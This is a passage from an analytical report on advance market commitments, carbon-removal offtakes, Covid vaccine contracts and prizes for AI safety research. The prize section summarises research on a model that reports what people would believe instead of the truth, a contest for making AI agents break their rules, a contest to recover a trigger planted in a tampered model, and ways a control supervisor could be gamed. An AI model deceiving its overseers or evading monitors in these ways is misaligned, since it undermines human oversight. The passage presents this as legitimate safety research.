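So the case for $3.50 depends on what else donors could have done with the money. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed after the price fell to around $3. They also point out that the Gavi price was far below the $12 or more paid by poorer countries in the Americas and the $137 paid by the US government.

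The copayment may have been a bigger mistake than the price. Its role as a kill switch was hardly needed for a vaccine that rich countries were already buying. By the designers' calculations, dropping the $0.20 charge would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of children immunised by 5%, even against the $150 alternative. India alone could have added about 53%. A free vaccine might not have persuaded India to start earlier, but a one-in-eleven chance that it would was enough to justify dropping the charge.

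New manufacturers were also slow to enter. UNICEF held back part of the fund at every round of contracts to attract them, but Serum did not join until ten years after the first contracts, and it got 5% of the fund. Gavi's final evaluation says the designers had expected a new product sooner, and that the delay left price competition weak. Kremer and colleagues think the reserved money may have encouraged Serum, though Serum also received substantial grants for development. Committing that money sooner, however, might have got more vaccine to children in the early years.

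### Who writes the specification?

The fake donors that distort quadratic funding would be of little use in an AMC, because payment depends on real deliveries. Companies have more to gain by influencing the terms before the competition opens.

Companies have an obvious reason to lobby over the target product profile. Pfizer's vaccine covered 13 strains and GSK's covered ten. A profile requiring all 13 would have left Pfizer without a competitor, while one requiring only seven would have made the old vaccine eligible for money meant for better ones. A company that sells hospital software could similarly push for a definition of a patching tool that only its own product meets. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may lobby hard to include their own approach and exclude their rivals', but they do not say that this happened in the pilot.

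Lobbying can also influence which problem gets an AMC. A company with a product close to market knows how much it stands to gain, whereas a laboratory with an early idea for a malaria vaccine may never be paid. Politicians also favor products close to market, since a distant one would probably arrive after they had left office. The pilot's move from malaria to pneumococcus fits this pattern, although the number of children dying of pneumococcal disease was itself a good reason for the change.

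Once donors have chosen a disease and set the money aside, the people who work out the details have little reason to save any of it. They succeed if a product reaches the market, and they would get no credit for setting a price so low that the only two suppliers withdrew. They also depend on those suppliers for information about costs.

An independent committee, like the one that judged vaccines in the pilot, can stop donors from tightening the requirements after a company has invested, and can stop a company from passing off a product that falls short. But it has to apply the product profile as written, even if a manufacturer helped write it.

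Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design AMCs for different products and compete for the same money. A group that let a supplier write its specification, or set too generous a price, would risk losing to a better proposal. Donors could also launch short-term and long-term AMCs together, so that politicians get an early success without abandoning the harder problems. Both ideas would require donors to wait before choosing a target, and companies with nearly finished products would lobby them to hurry.

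## Do advance commitments work for products far from market?

The pneumococcal pilot had two big advantages. Its vaccines were nearly finished, and Gavi intended to keep buying them after the subsidy ran out. Two later programmes each lacked one of these. In 2020, governments ordered Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether one would work. Frontier, a group of companies that buys permanent carbon removal, is trying to create a market for it even though it has almost no natural buyers.

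### A product nobody needs to buy

Removing carbon dioxide from the air benefits everyone on Earth, which encourages free riding. The buyer gets little beyond the right to claim credit for the removal, whereas a hospital that buys a patching tool also protects itself.

Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier in 2022 with $925 million in pledges, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. In June 2026, a group including Stripe, Google, Salesforce and Anthropic added $915 million.

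Frontier's *Apply*, a guide for suppliers, describes two kinds of purchase. A prepurchase, typically worth up to $1.5 million, pays a young company before it has removed any carbon. An offtake, typically worth $10 million to $50 million, is a binding contract to buy tons at an agreed price "if and when delivered". Only the offtake is pull funding. A company that fails after a prepurchase has already been paid, so the buyer takes the same risk as with a grant.

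A small prepayment can provide the evidence that justifies a large purchase commitment later. Frontier's members did this with Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste deep underground. In 2023 they prepaid for 1,666 tons of carbon removal. After Vaulted had delivered all of it, they signed a $58.3 million offtake agreement for 152,480 tons, or $382 per ton, with options on later tons at lower prices, as Bioenergy Insight's *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep* reports.

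Frontier makes a weaker promise to potential suppliers than the pilot did. In the pilot, an independent committee judged eligibility. Frontier publishes criteria, such as storage for over 1,000 years, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a purchase, and its staff choose each supplier using "both data and judgment". An unknown laboratory therefore can't count on being paid if it succeeds. Frontier also has to pick promising teams, as a grant-maker does.

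### Five percent delivered

By October 2026, Frontier's members had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tons, according to Frontier's *Progress* page. That is an average of about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%. At the average price, those tons would have cost about $34 million, so nearly all the pledged money is unspent.

Part of the gap is due to timing. *Oman’s 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals* (Gulam, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Frontier's members agreed to pay $11.7 million for 20,932 tons from 44.01, a company that turns carbon dioxide into rock underground. The deal raised the contracted total at once, but the tons aren't due until between 2028 and 2031. Deliveries are also growing quickly from a tiny base, with more than two-thirds of the tons delivered so far arriving since November 2025.

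But some tons are late. In a January letter to its members, Frontier (2026) acknowledged that many suppliers had faced delays or fallen short of their contracts in 2025. Some had trouble with equipment, while others were waiting for a registry to verify their results or for underground storage to open. Frontier points instead to new plants. In 2025 suppliers started building capacity to remove 1.4 million tons a year, about 60 times what they delivered that year. This is encouraging, but the plants under construction have not removed any carbon yet.

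Latitude Media reports that Frontier's contracts don't penalize a supplier that delivers a minimum share of the year's tons. If the supplier misses the minimum, the buyer can end the contract but can't claim damages. Such lenient terms on delays are sensible for the first plant of its kind, since a company that feared a lawsuit might never sign. But they also let suppliers promise too much at little risk, which is another reason to give more weight to deliveries than to contracts.

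An offtake doesn't pay for construction either. The supplier has to take the contract to investors and persuade them that the technology will work. American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026) describes carbon dioxide removal (CDR) start-ups closing without having delivered any tons, and investors becoming much harder to find. Under an offtake, the buyer pays nothing if a supplier fails, but the field loses a team. If many teams fail for lack of cash, a promise to pay on delivery will not produce much.

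### Are costs coming down?

According to Trellis' *Here's the contract Stripe, Shopify, Meta and Alphabet use for carbon removal*, Frontier's members had agreed by August 2024 to pay $317 million for 571,776 tons of carbon removal. That is an average of $554 a ton. By November 2025 the average for all contracts had fallen to $363, but contracts added since then have averaged $415.

These averages are a poor guide to costs because they mix methods with very different prices. Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary demand for CDR*, compared prices across the whole market for ten methods. Between 2024 and 2025, the average price rose for seven, fell for two and stayed the same for one. For machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, it rose from $315 to $593 a ton. Few deals disclose a price, so one expensive contract can move an average a lot. Sellers may also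 have charged less than their costs in earlier years. Still, the data show no sign of a general fall in prices.

In *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), Frontier projects much lower costs once the methods operate at a huge scale. It projects $80 to $120 a ton for spreading crushed rock to absorb carbon dioxide, a method with very little real-world data. For direct air capture it projects $200 to $300, although it asks for a path to below $100 in its own criteria. In *Durable CDR Market Update*, an analysis for the data company CDR.fyi, Rink (2026) doubts that prices are heading for $100.

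It is also hard to say how much of the industry's growth Frontier caused. The field grew from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds in 2026, but Microsoft bought far more carbon removal than Frontier over that period. The best evidence that Frontier made a difference is that its members were the first offtake customers for five of the seven companies they signed offtakes with in 2025.

### Vaccines: paying for factories before the results

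In 2020, demand for Covid-19 vaccines was never in doubt, but the science was uncertain. Every month of delay was extremely expensive, so governments wanted companies to build factories "at risk", meaning before trials had shown whether their vaccines worked.

The US government signed production contracts with six companies. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, sets out the terms:

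| Company | Price of first 100 million doses | When the government paid | Authorised in the US by March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | Yes |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | At milestones before authorisation | Yes |
| Janssen | $1.0 billion | At milestones before authorisation | Yes |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | At milestones before authorisation | No |
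| Novavax | $1.6 billion | At milestones before authorisation | No |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | At milestones before authorisation | No |

Pfizer's contract was almost pure pull funding. Moncef Slaoui, who led the American programme, told Michigan Public (2021) that the company wanted no money up front, only the assurance of a market. Its German partner, BioNTech, did get development money from Germany. Moderna, which was much smaller and had never brought a product to market, received about $955 million for development, then payments during production that helped its cash flow. It also earned an extra $3 a dose for winning authorisation by the end of January 2021.

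Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines were authorised a week apart and cost the government about the same per dose. If Moderna's development money is spread over the 300 million doses ordered by February 2021, its vaccine cost roughly $19 a dose, compared with $19.50 for Pfizer's first 100 million. Pull funding saves the government money when a vaccine fails. Pfizer would have received nothing if its vaccine had failed, whereas the other contracts generally required the government to pay for work already done. In return for taking that risk, the government got inspectors inside the other five companies' factories and the right to have someone else make a vaccine if its developer abandoned it.

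Pull funding alone would probably have cost more overall. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five vaccine candidates. Each needs a $10 billion factory, big enough to vaccinate 250 million people in three months. The least promising has an 18.4% chance of success. If its developer has to pay for the factory, it will take part only if success brings in at least $10 billion ÷ 0.184, or about $54 billion, which is $217 for each person vaccinated. A government that can't tell the candidates apart has to offer all five the same price, so it overpays those with better odds.

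| How the government pays | Expected cost for five candidates |
|---|---|
| Pays for all the factories | $50 billion |
| Pays 85% of factory costs, plus $33 per person vaccinated | about $53 billion |
| Pays only for successful vaccines | about $70 billion |

The last figure extends their example using the same assumptions. Athey and colleagues prefer the mixture, even though paying for everything looks cheaper. A company that risks none of its own money has little reason to control costs or drop a hopeless vaccine, and some companies would apply with no realistic chance of success. Leaving 15% of the cost with the company discourages such behavior for an extra $3 billion.

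### What was speed worth?

Suppose the pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month and vaccine factories take three months to build. Building them during the trials instead of afterwards brings vaccination forward by three months and saves $3 trillion. Athey's team get the same figure when they run this comparison in a more detailed model from *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021). Doubling the world's capacity would have been worth another $2.6 trillion.

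Companies had little reason to create this value on their own. A firm with an order for a billion people at $40 each earns $40 billion whether it delivers in a month or a year, but delivering in a month takes twelve times the capacity. The capacity to vaccinate one more person a year was worth about $6,200 to the world, while manufacturers were paid between $6 and $40 per person. As in the pneumococcal pilot, the remedy is to pay for capacity as well as doses.

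These estimates measure the value of speed, not how much the contracts sped things up. Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), a blog post by one of Castillo's co-authors, says that advance commitments were worth $2.4 trillion if they raised capacity from two billion courses to three, but nobody has shown that they did. Still, with gains this large, the contracts would have paid for themselves many times over even if they had brought vaccines forward by only a few days.

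Based on their model, the same economists had urged the US government to back 27 candidates at an expected cost of $55.5 billion. It backed six for about $18 billion. The advice to back so many looks weaker in hindsight, because the economists had given even the best candidates a 29% chance of success, and five of the six eventually won authorisation in the United States or Europe. Officials may have had information that wasn't in the model, or they may have been lucky. In either case, the argument for building more capacity for each candidate still holds.

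### The back of the queue

If a factory's output is fixed, a country that orders doses makes everyone behind it in the queue wait longer. This happened even among rich countries. By the agreed date, AstraZeneca had delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it owed the European Union, while it filled orders in Britain. The EU sued for €10 per dose for each day of delay, but the judge relaxed the deadlines and capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total.

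Poorer countries fared much worse. Many had vaccinated less than 5% of their people by the end of 2021. An international scheme called COVAX was meant to pool the world's purchases. Rich countries joined it, but most bought the bulk of their vaccines directly from manufacturers. COVAX had too little money to compete with those countries for early doses or to pay for much extra capacity.

Each country's choice was reasonable given what it stood to gain. Athey and colleagues report that the best programme of early factory investment would have brought benefits of $923 per person in the United States and about 60 cents in the average low-income country, where their model justified backing only one or two vaccine candidates. Like quadratic funding, the model gives little weight to people with little money. It also can't explain why vaccination stayed low later. At the start of 2021, enough capacity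 to vaccinate 40% of people in low-income countries within a year would have been worth $350 per person covered, far above the price of a vaccine. Loans for buying vaccines came late, and many people may have lost interest by the time supply was plentiful.

Contracts for capacity would have made the conflict less severe, because a factory that has served its first customer can serve the next. More capacity also helps the people at the back of the queue most. If the queue is a year long, doubling output saves two weeks for someone one month from the front and six months for the person at the end. This works only if companies can get the materials to expand, since otherwise countries compete for factories instead of doses.

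Rich countries can't be forced into a fairer scheme, and the same team found that they would leave one that allocated vaccines by population and charged countries by income. A donor who wants poor countries to get vaccines early therefore has to reserve capacity for them before demand surges.

### Who will pay in 2040?

Pull funding costs more the longer investors must wait to be paid. Suppose a technology needs $20 million now and has an even chance of working. Investors who want a 10% annual return would need a promise of $44 million if the payment came in one year, and about $104 million if it came in ten. If they also saw a one-in-four chance that the buyer would be gone in ten years, they would need $138 million. A $20 million grant would pay for the same work, provided the sponsor could pick the right team.

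Carbon removal shows that the risk of losing the buyer is real. Microsoft had bought 78.5% of all the permanent carbon removal on record by April 2026, according to Rink. Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reports that Microsoft staff told at least three developers that month that it was shelving contracts under negotiation. Microsoft told S&P Global that adjusting one part of its climate strategy did not signal a broader retreat, and Enki AI's *DAC Market Dynamics, Microsoft’s 52 Mt Portfolio, Bio Circ Deal* lists a large new purchase in May. But Microsoft had never promised to keep buying, and its climate goal did not bind it to. Frontier's new round of funding gives developers more security because it uses binding contracts of eight to ten years, which can run as far as 2040.

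Over so many years, the specification will have to change. Frontier fixes the result it wants, such as permanent storage at a low cost, and revises its list of favoured methods as evidence comes in. That has let it add crushed rock, which few companies were working on, and exclude biochar, a kind of charcoal that made up 80% of the market's deliveries in 2025. The danger is that existing suppliers will shape the revisions. Frontier plans to concentrate its new money on 10 to 15 large bets, some of them on existing suppliers, which have delivery records that newcomers lack. But it also publishes past applications and its contract template, and still offers small prepurchases to new teams. A stronger safeguard would be an outside committee that approves each change and applies it only to new contracts.

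A commitment to buy a product that is far from market also needs someone to check the product. Vaccine buyers could rely on drug regulators and large trials, but when Frontier started, there were no independent standards for permanent carbon removal. Registries now verify deliveries for all the main methods, but Johnstone and colleagues find few independent studies of how well those methods perform, and large uncertainties for rock spread on fields and minerals added to the sea. Buyers who want to report progress and sellers who want to be paid both gain from a high count, and neither would notice if a ton had not been removed. It helps that Frontier pays for fewer tons when the measurement is uncertain, but whoever does the measuring should still not depend on either side for future work.

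The hardest requirement to meet is having a buyer after the commitment ends. Removing a billion tons a year at $100 each would cost $100 billion annually, about 54 times everything Frontier's members have pledged since 2022. Only governments could create that much demand, by buying carbon removal themselves or making polluters buy it. Frontier now wants every deal to have a plausible route to such demand by the time its contract expires. According to the advocacy group Carbon180, the 2026 US budget has roughly $116 million for carbon removal, including a federal purchasing programme. Even if all of that money went to purchases at Frontier's average price, it would buy only about 310,000 tons. Rink expects government policy to fall well short of replacing Microsoft's purchases before 2029.

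Vaccine makers face the same problem between pandemics. Athey and colleagues note that Africa's first Covid-19 vaccine factory was short of orders by 2022. They cite an estimate that spending $60 billion on spare capacity and supplies, and then $2.2 billion a year, would produce an average global net benefit of $28 billion a year. A government that funded this would have to keep paying for readiness even in years when nobody used the factories.

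## What have prizes for AI safety research achieved?

A buyer of carbon removal can at least say what a ton is. Sponsors of prizes for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have rarely been able to describe what they wanted to buy. Five contests held before 2025 paid out about $680,000 between them, a third of what DARPA gave each of its finalists for one year's work:

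| Contest | What it asked for | Prizes | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | Any useful idea about alignment | 17 | $60,000 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | Ways to make a model report what it knows | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | Tasks that larger models do worse | 11 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | Progress on two named problems | 7, plus 5 honourable mentions | $66,000 |
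| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Essays that might change a funder's mind | 6 | $225,000 |

### An open call, 2017–2019

Entrants to the AI Alignment Prize could submit any technical, philosophical or strategic idea they had posted publicly, and the organisers chose winners using their own judgement. The researcher Paul Christiano funded the prize. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement*, reported over 40 entries to the first round and tripled the planned prize money of $5,000. The next three rounds drew 37, 12 and 10 entries. NunoSempere, in *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total paid as $50,000, but the rounds listed on the same page ($15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000) add up to $60,000, which matches the organisers' announcements.

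Entries fell even though the prize money per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last. After the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) guessed that the deadline had been too short and more than doubled the time, but entries didn't recover. They also limited each person to one entry, which may explain part of the final drop. In the comments on the closing *Announcement*, the organiser who had suggested stopping doubted that anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000.

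The prize did get some work written. Scott Garrabrant won the first round with a taxonomy of what can go wrong when someone optimises a proxy instead of the real goal. A fifth of it had been in a drafts folder for months, and Garrabrant said it would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. Another researcher then helped turn the taxonomy into a formal paper. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round with an essay setting out a research agenda, thought it would probably not exist without the prize, or would have come much later.

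The second round's top prize probably changed less, since it went to a 67-page paper that, according to one commenter, was already in the works. In a reply to the announcement (Mowshowitz and Slepnev 2018), a commenter who was evidently Christiano defended the choice, arguing that the aim was for people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and that if a prize paid only for work it had caused, every winner would have to make a show of having needed it. This is fair, but a prize run that way is closer to retroactive funding than to an inducement.

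### Beating the counterexamples, 2022

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, set a much narrower problem. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system's internal state may reflect the theft, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. Training the system on people's answers could therefore teach it to give the answer a person would believe, in this case that the diamond is still there. ARC wanted a training method that reliably produces the true answer, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

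*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered money for proposals that fell short of a full solution. A proposal earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had published, even if the judges could defeat it with a new one. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it hadn't considered if the idea was promising enough or took a new insight to defeat.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize and paid nobody more than $20,000. According to its *ELK prize results*, the 32 prizes totalled $250,000 and the honourable mentions $24,000. The largest group of winners proposed rewarding an AI system when its answers helped a second AI system. ARC objected that a false answer could carry useful information in its wording. Some entrants responded by restricting the wording and requiring answers to be consistent. ARC then had to imagine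 information hidden in details nobody could check, such as events on the dark side of the moon, and it awarded those entrants prizes for forcing that extra step.

This was a clever way to reward partial progress, but it tested whether a proposal went beyond what ARC had thought of, not whether it would work. ARC had counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. It said that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered, though several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. It also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. ARC later described its central problem in ELK as how to formalise the assumption that quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. None of the winning families of proposals had taken that approach.

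### Scores and proofs, 2022–2023

The Inverse Scaling Prize came closest to a contest that a computer could mark. It asked for sets of at least 300 questions on which language models do worse as they grow, because the usual kind of progress might not fix such failures. In one winning task, a model has to repeat a sentence that contains a typo, and larger models correct the typo more often. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest offered up to $250,000 and received 99 submissions. Eleven entries won the lowest prize, $5,000 each, and none met the criteria for the larger prizes.

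The organisers could not rely on the score alone. A list of true-or-false questions with the answers switched would almost certainly show inverse scaling, because better models would match the answer key less often. So the organisers had people check the answers. They also retested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, because entrants could choose questions that exploited quirks of one company's models.

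Even with these precautions, most of the winning results didn't hold up in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered on six of the eleven tasks, and that including one worked example in the prompt stopped the steady decline on all of them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) draws on the contest's findings and extends the idea of inverse scaling, presenting tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

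The AI Alignment Awards rewarded both proofs and open-ended proposals, which makes them easy to compare. Orpheus16 and Olive Branch (2023), in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, describe the seven winners from 118 submissions. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two sensible requirements for an AI system that people can switch off contradict each other. One is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the system should prefer the action with the higher expected value. The other is that if an action is better than its alternative when shutdown happens and also when it doesn't, the system should prefer it, whatever it does to the chance of shutdown. Four actions with made-up values are enough to show the conflict:

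| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The rule on equal chances requires the system to prefer A to B and C to D. The other rule requires it to prefer B to C and D to A, because the preferred option is one point better either way. The system's preferences are therefore circular. A reader can check this in a few minutes without trusting Snyder or the judges. But the proof doesn't show that the result is important, so the contest relied for that on a judge, Nate Soares, who expected it to be useful for analysing other proposals.

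The $16,000 top prize went to Elliott Thornley, who proved related theorems and added a speculative training method. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a framework on how AI systems acquire goals. The judge John Wentworth praised the author's grasp of the issue but wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising". Wentworth said another winner's main idea was new to him, but a commenter pointed to two papers by Yoav Shoham that had already attempted something similar.

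The AI Worldviews Contest was the most open-ended of the five. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, it sought considerations that could influence the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's views on AI risk and timelines. Open Philanthropy gave $50,000 each to an essay arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in advanced AI within 30 years and to one disputing an argument from evolution that alignment will suddenly fail. Only Open Philanthropy could say whether such essays had changed its views.

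### Contests in 2025 and 2026

Some recent contests have targets that are much easier to check. Nusca (2026) reports in *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents* that the security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 for getting AI agents to break their rules in simulated environments. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest, which released new challenges until 2 November. Each success exposes a weakness that a developer can try to fix. The sponsors presumably find this useful, but companies that sell agents have commercial reasons to test them even without a contest.

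Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that contestants in the company's first public contest, in September 2024, found every developer's models relatively easy to break, and that developers have since made their models substantially more robust. How much the contests contributed is unclear. Contestants find only the failures they look for, so a model that resists every attack in a contest could still be unsafe in other ways.

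Delaney's July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes* mentions a smaller contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. They could recognise the right answer because they had planted the trigger themselves, as DARPA had done with its flaws. A method that finds a planted trigger may still miss a harmful tendency that arises by accident in training.

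A contest with a clear score can attract many entrants. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in a contest on puzzles that people can solve without training. The best entry scored 24%. The contest tests capability, not safety, and has no connection to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its popularity is still relevant to safety prizes because entrants could learn from the score whether a change had helped, while ELK entrants had to wait for ARC's opinion.

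### New ideas or new people?

The older contests produced few ideas that researchers later built on, but ideas were only part of the aim. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that a major purpose of its ELK prize was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. One winner, who had been on the LessWrong forum for about a month, wrote in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award made them want to try harder. Holden Karnofsky, better known for giving grants than for alignment research, would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

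Alexander Turner is the clearest newcomer among the AI Alignment Prize's winners. He was researching molecule design when he won a prize in the third round for work done in his spare time, and he shared first place in the fourth. But the prize was not solely responsible for his entry into the field. Turner had developed the idea as part of an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, and by his second win, CHAI (2019) described him as a former intern.

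Much of the money went to people who needed less encouragement. Of the $45,000 paid after the first round, $28,500 went to earlier winners or teams that included one. A participant suggested that about 30 people had tried once and given up because the winning entries looked too polished to match. The organiser who ended the prize came to think that beginners need gradual rewards and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might work better than a competition.

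Others thought a year was too short to judge. If a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, early prizes will go to them, and outsiders will spend months learning the field only if they trust that the prizes will continue. ARC's contest had a small version of this problem. ARC had announced that it might close the contest early, and one reader hesitated to start in case it did.

Larger prizes may not attract better people. Austin, a commenter on the forum version of *AI safety prizes* (2026), thought Open Philanthropy's high-paying essay contests were less successful than a blog's book-review contest, which was very good at finding talented writers. In his view, organisers underestimate the work of seeking out entrants and giving them quick feedback.

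### A prize without a finish line

For much of alignment, nobody can yet write a test that only good solutions would pass. In the diamond example, a sponsor could mark a system's answers in a laboratory, where the organisers know whether the diamond is in the vault. But the dangerous cases are those in which people can't tell, so nobody could mark the answers. A system that had only learned to repeat what people believe would get full marks on every question that people could mark correctly.

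An entry can meet a measurable target without making anything safer. Delaney suggests a contest in AI control, which aims to limit the harm a misaligned model can do. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches malicious actions by a stronger one. Suppose the test has 1,000 actions, 20 of them malicious, and the prize goes to any supervisor that catches at least 19. A program could win by flagging all 1,000. The sponsor could rule this out by allowing only ten false alarms, but the test's malicious model might leave the same odd comment in its code every time. A program that searches for that comment would catch all 20 malicious actions with no false alarms, yet be useless against models that don't leave it.

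Testing on hidden models, as McKenzie and colleagues did, would prevent this trick. But the hidden models must already exist, and the recovery on six inverse scaling tasks suggests that results may not carry over to the next generation of models.

A quick investigation by Rethink Priorities in 2022 concluded that the main obstacle to a very large alignment prize was the lack of a good question. It proposed launching such a prize only if nearly all alignment researchers accepted the question, the intended entrants liked it and a committed sceptic had tried to find flaws in it. One candidate question at the time was how to make image recognition almost immune to deliberately misleading pictures without lowering its average performance. Judges could check solutions fairly well, but the problem is a small part of alignment.

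### Paying in hindsight

Delaney makes the usual case for prizes, that a funder may know the goal but not who will reach it. He is most hopeful about using them to develop ways of verifying how people use computing power. For example, a funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. Delaney thinks prizes are probably a poor fit for AI policy work, and doubts that anyone could write a detailed technical specification for solving alignment. Instead, a panel of researchers with diverse views could award "perhaps billions" once they were almost certain that somebody had solved it. But he expects progress to come in many small steps, so he doesn't favour a single large prize at the end.

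He also sees advantages in paying later. A donor whose investments double in a year could then offer twice as much, and future AI systems might help with the judging. A commenter replied that investment growth is a reason to wait only if the donor's investments outperform the researcher's. If both could double their money in a year, $1 million now would be worth as much to the researcher as $2 million then. The donor probably has better investments, but a researcher without savings needs money for rent in the meantime.

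Another commenter proposed a "Rolling Hindsight prize" for whoever had most helped things go well in a given year, without specifying a problem to solve. Each of ten years would be judged by ten juries, the first meeting one year later and the last ten years later, and each jury would award $10 million. The 100 awards would cost $1 billion, with payments peaking at $100 million in the eleventh year. Later juries could correct earlier ones, for instance by rewarding a paper that everyone ignored until a laboratory used it. The proposal depends on choosing jurors whose views researchers can predict, since otherwise nobody would know what to work on.

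Tradable impact certificates are meant to get money to researchers sooner. A researcher sells an investor the right to any later reward and lives on the proceeds. If a year's work costs $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of earning a reward, the investor needs a reward of at least $500,000 to break even. In *Retroactive funding for alignment*, one organiser suggests linking several funders, so that an early funder can buy work that a later one may reward. Payments could also depend on whether humanity had survived another year or survived the arrival of human-level AI. The danger is that investors would share in the reward if a risky project went well but wouldn't pay for the damage if it went badly, because a certificate can't be worth less than zero.

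### Judges, salaries and missing money

Prizes judged by experts don't need an exact target, but entrants may write what the judges like. Rethink Priorities also doubted that outsiders would spend months on a problem if winning meant persuading five particular alignment researchers. Juries that meet years later have more evidence, such as whether developers adopted a method, but they still couldn't easily tell which research had prevented a disaster.

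Researchers also need salaries. Rethink Priorities guessed that a moderately successful giant prize might attract 175,000 hours of research. For a $100 million prize, that is about $570 an hour, or $1.1 million for a full working year, and salaries would fund steadier work for much less. The estimate is very rough, since it assumes a fortieth of the interest that the Millennium Prizes in mathematics attracted. The hourly figure also assumes that somebody wins. If nobody does, the sponsor keeps the money and the researchers go unpaid. Delaney proposes combining grants with prizes and rewarding partial results that teams agree to share, which would also reduce the secrecy and duplicated work that prizes encourage.

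It is also uncertain whether funders will have the money to pay the prizes. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending the Future Fund, a large backer of AI safety work. Oliver Z confirmed that one competition had lost its funding as a result. The organiser who promoted impact certificates spent about two years trying to start a market for them, but after the collapse could not find anyone willing to pay the eventual rewards.

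Delaney recommends setting up prizes through a reputable fund with very little risk of bankruptcy. This would protect researchers from a donor's later financial troubles, but it conflicts with his argument for waiting, because a fund that invests in AI companies in the hope of doubling its money could lose much of it before the jury meets.

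## Which mechanism suits which kind of AI safety and resilience work?

Nearly all the large sums that funders announced for AI safety and resilience in 2026 are push funding. The largest commitment is $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's resilience programme, does not say in *Resilience in the age of AI* how the money will be split between the two causes, and gives no deadline beyond "the years ahead". The resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants by mid-2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the Foundation's chair, Taylor (2026), expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes.

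Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 to work on alignment. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant is conditional on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Neither condition depends on research results, so the grant is push funding in stages.

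Britain's October 2026 security package totals £415 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. The Shield includes a £25 million "challenge fund" for British AI and cybersecurity innovators. HM Treasury doesn't state whether they will receive the money before or after they produce results, though the name suggests a prize. The AI Security Institute's earlier Challenge Fund awarded grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so the new one may well be push funding too.

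OpenAI and Anthropic are also contributing up to £200 million for a new biosecurity laboratory. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that this consists of credits, model access and technical support rather than cash. Excluding this support, the Foundation's resilience grants, the Resolution grant and the British package total roughly $840 million. Even if all £25 million turned out to be prize money, pull funding would be only about 4% of that total.

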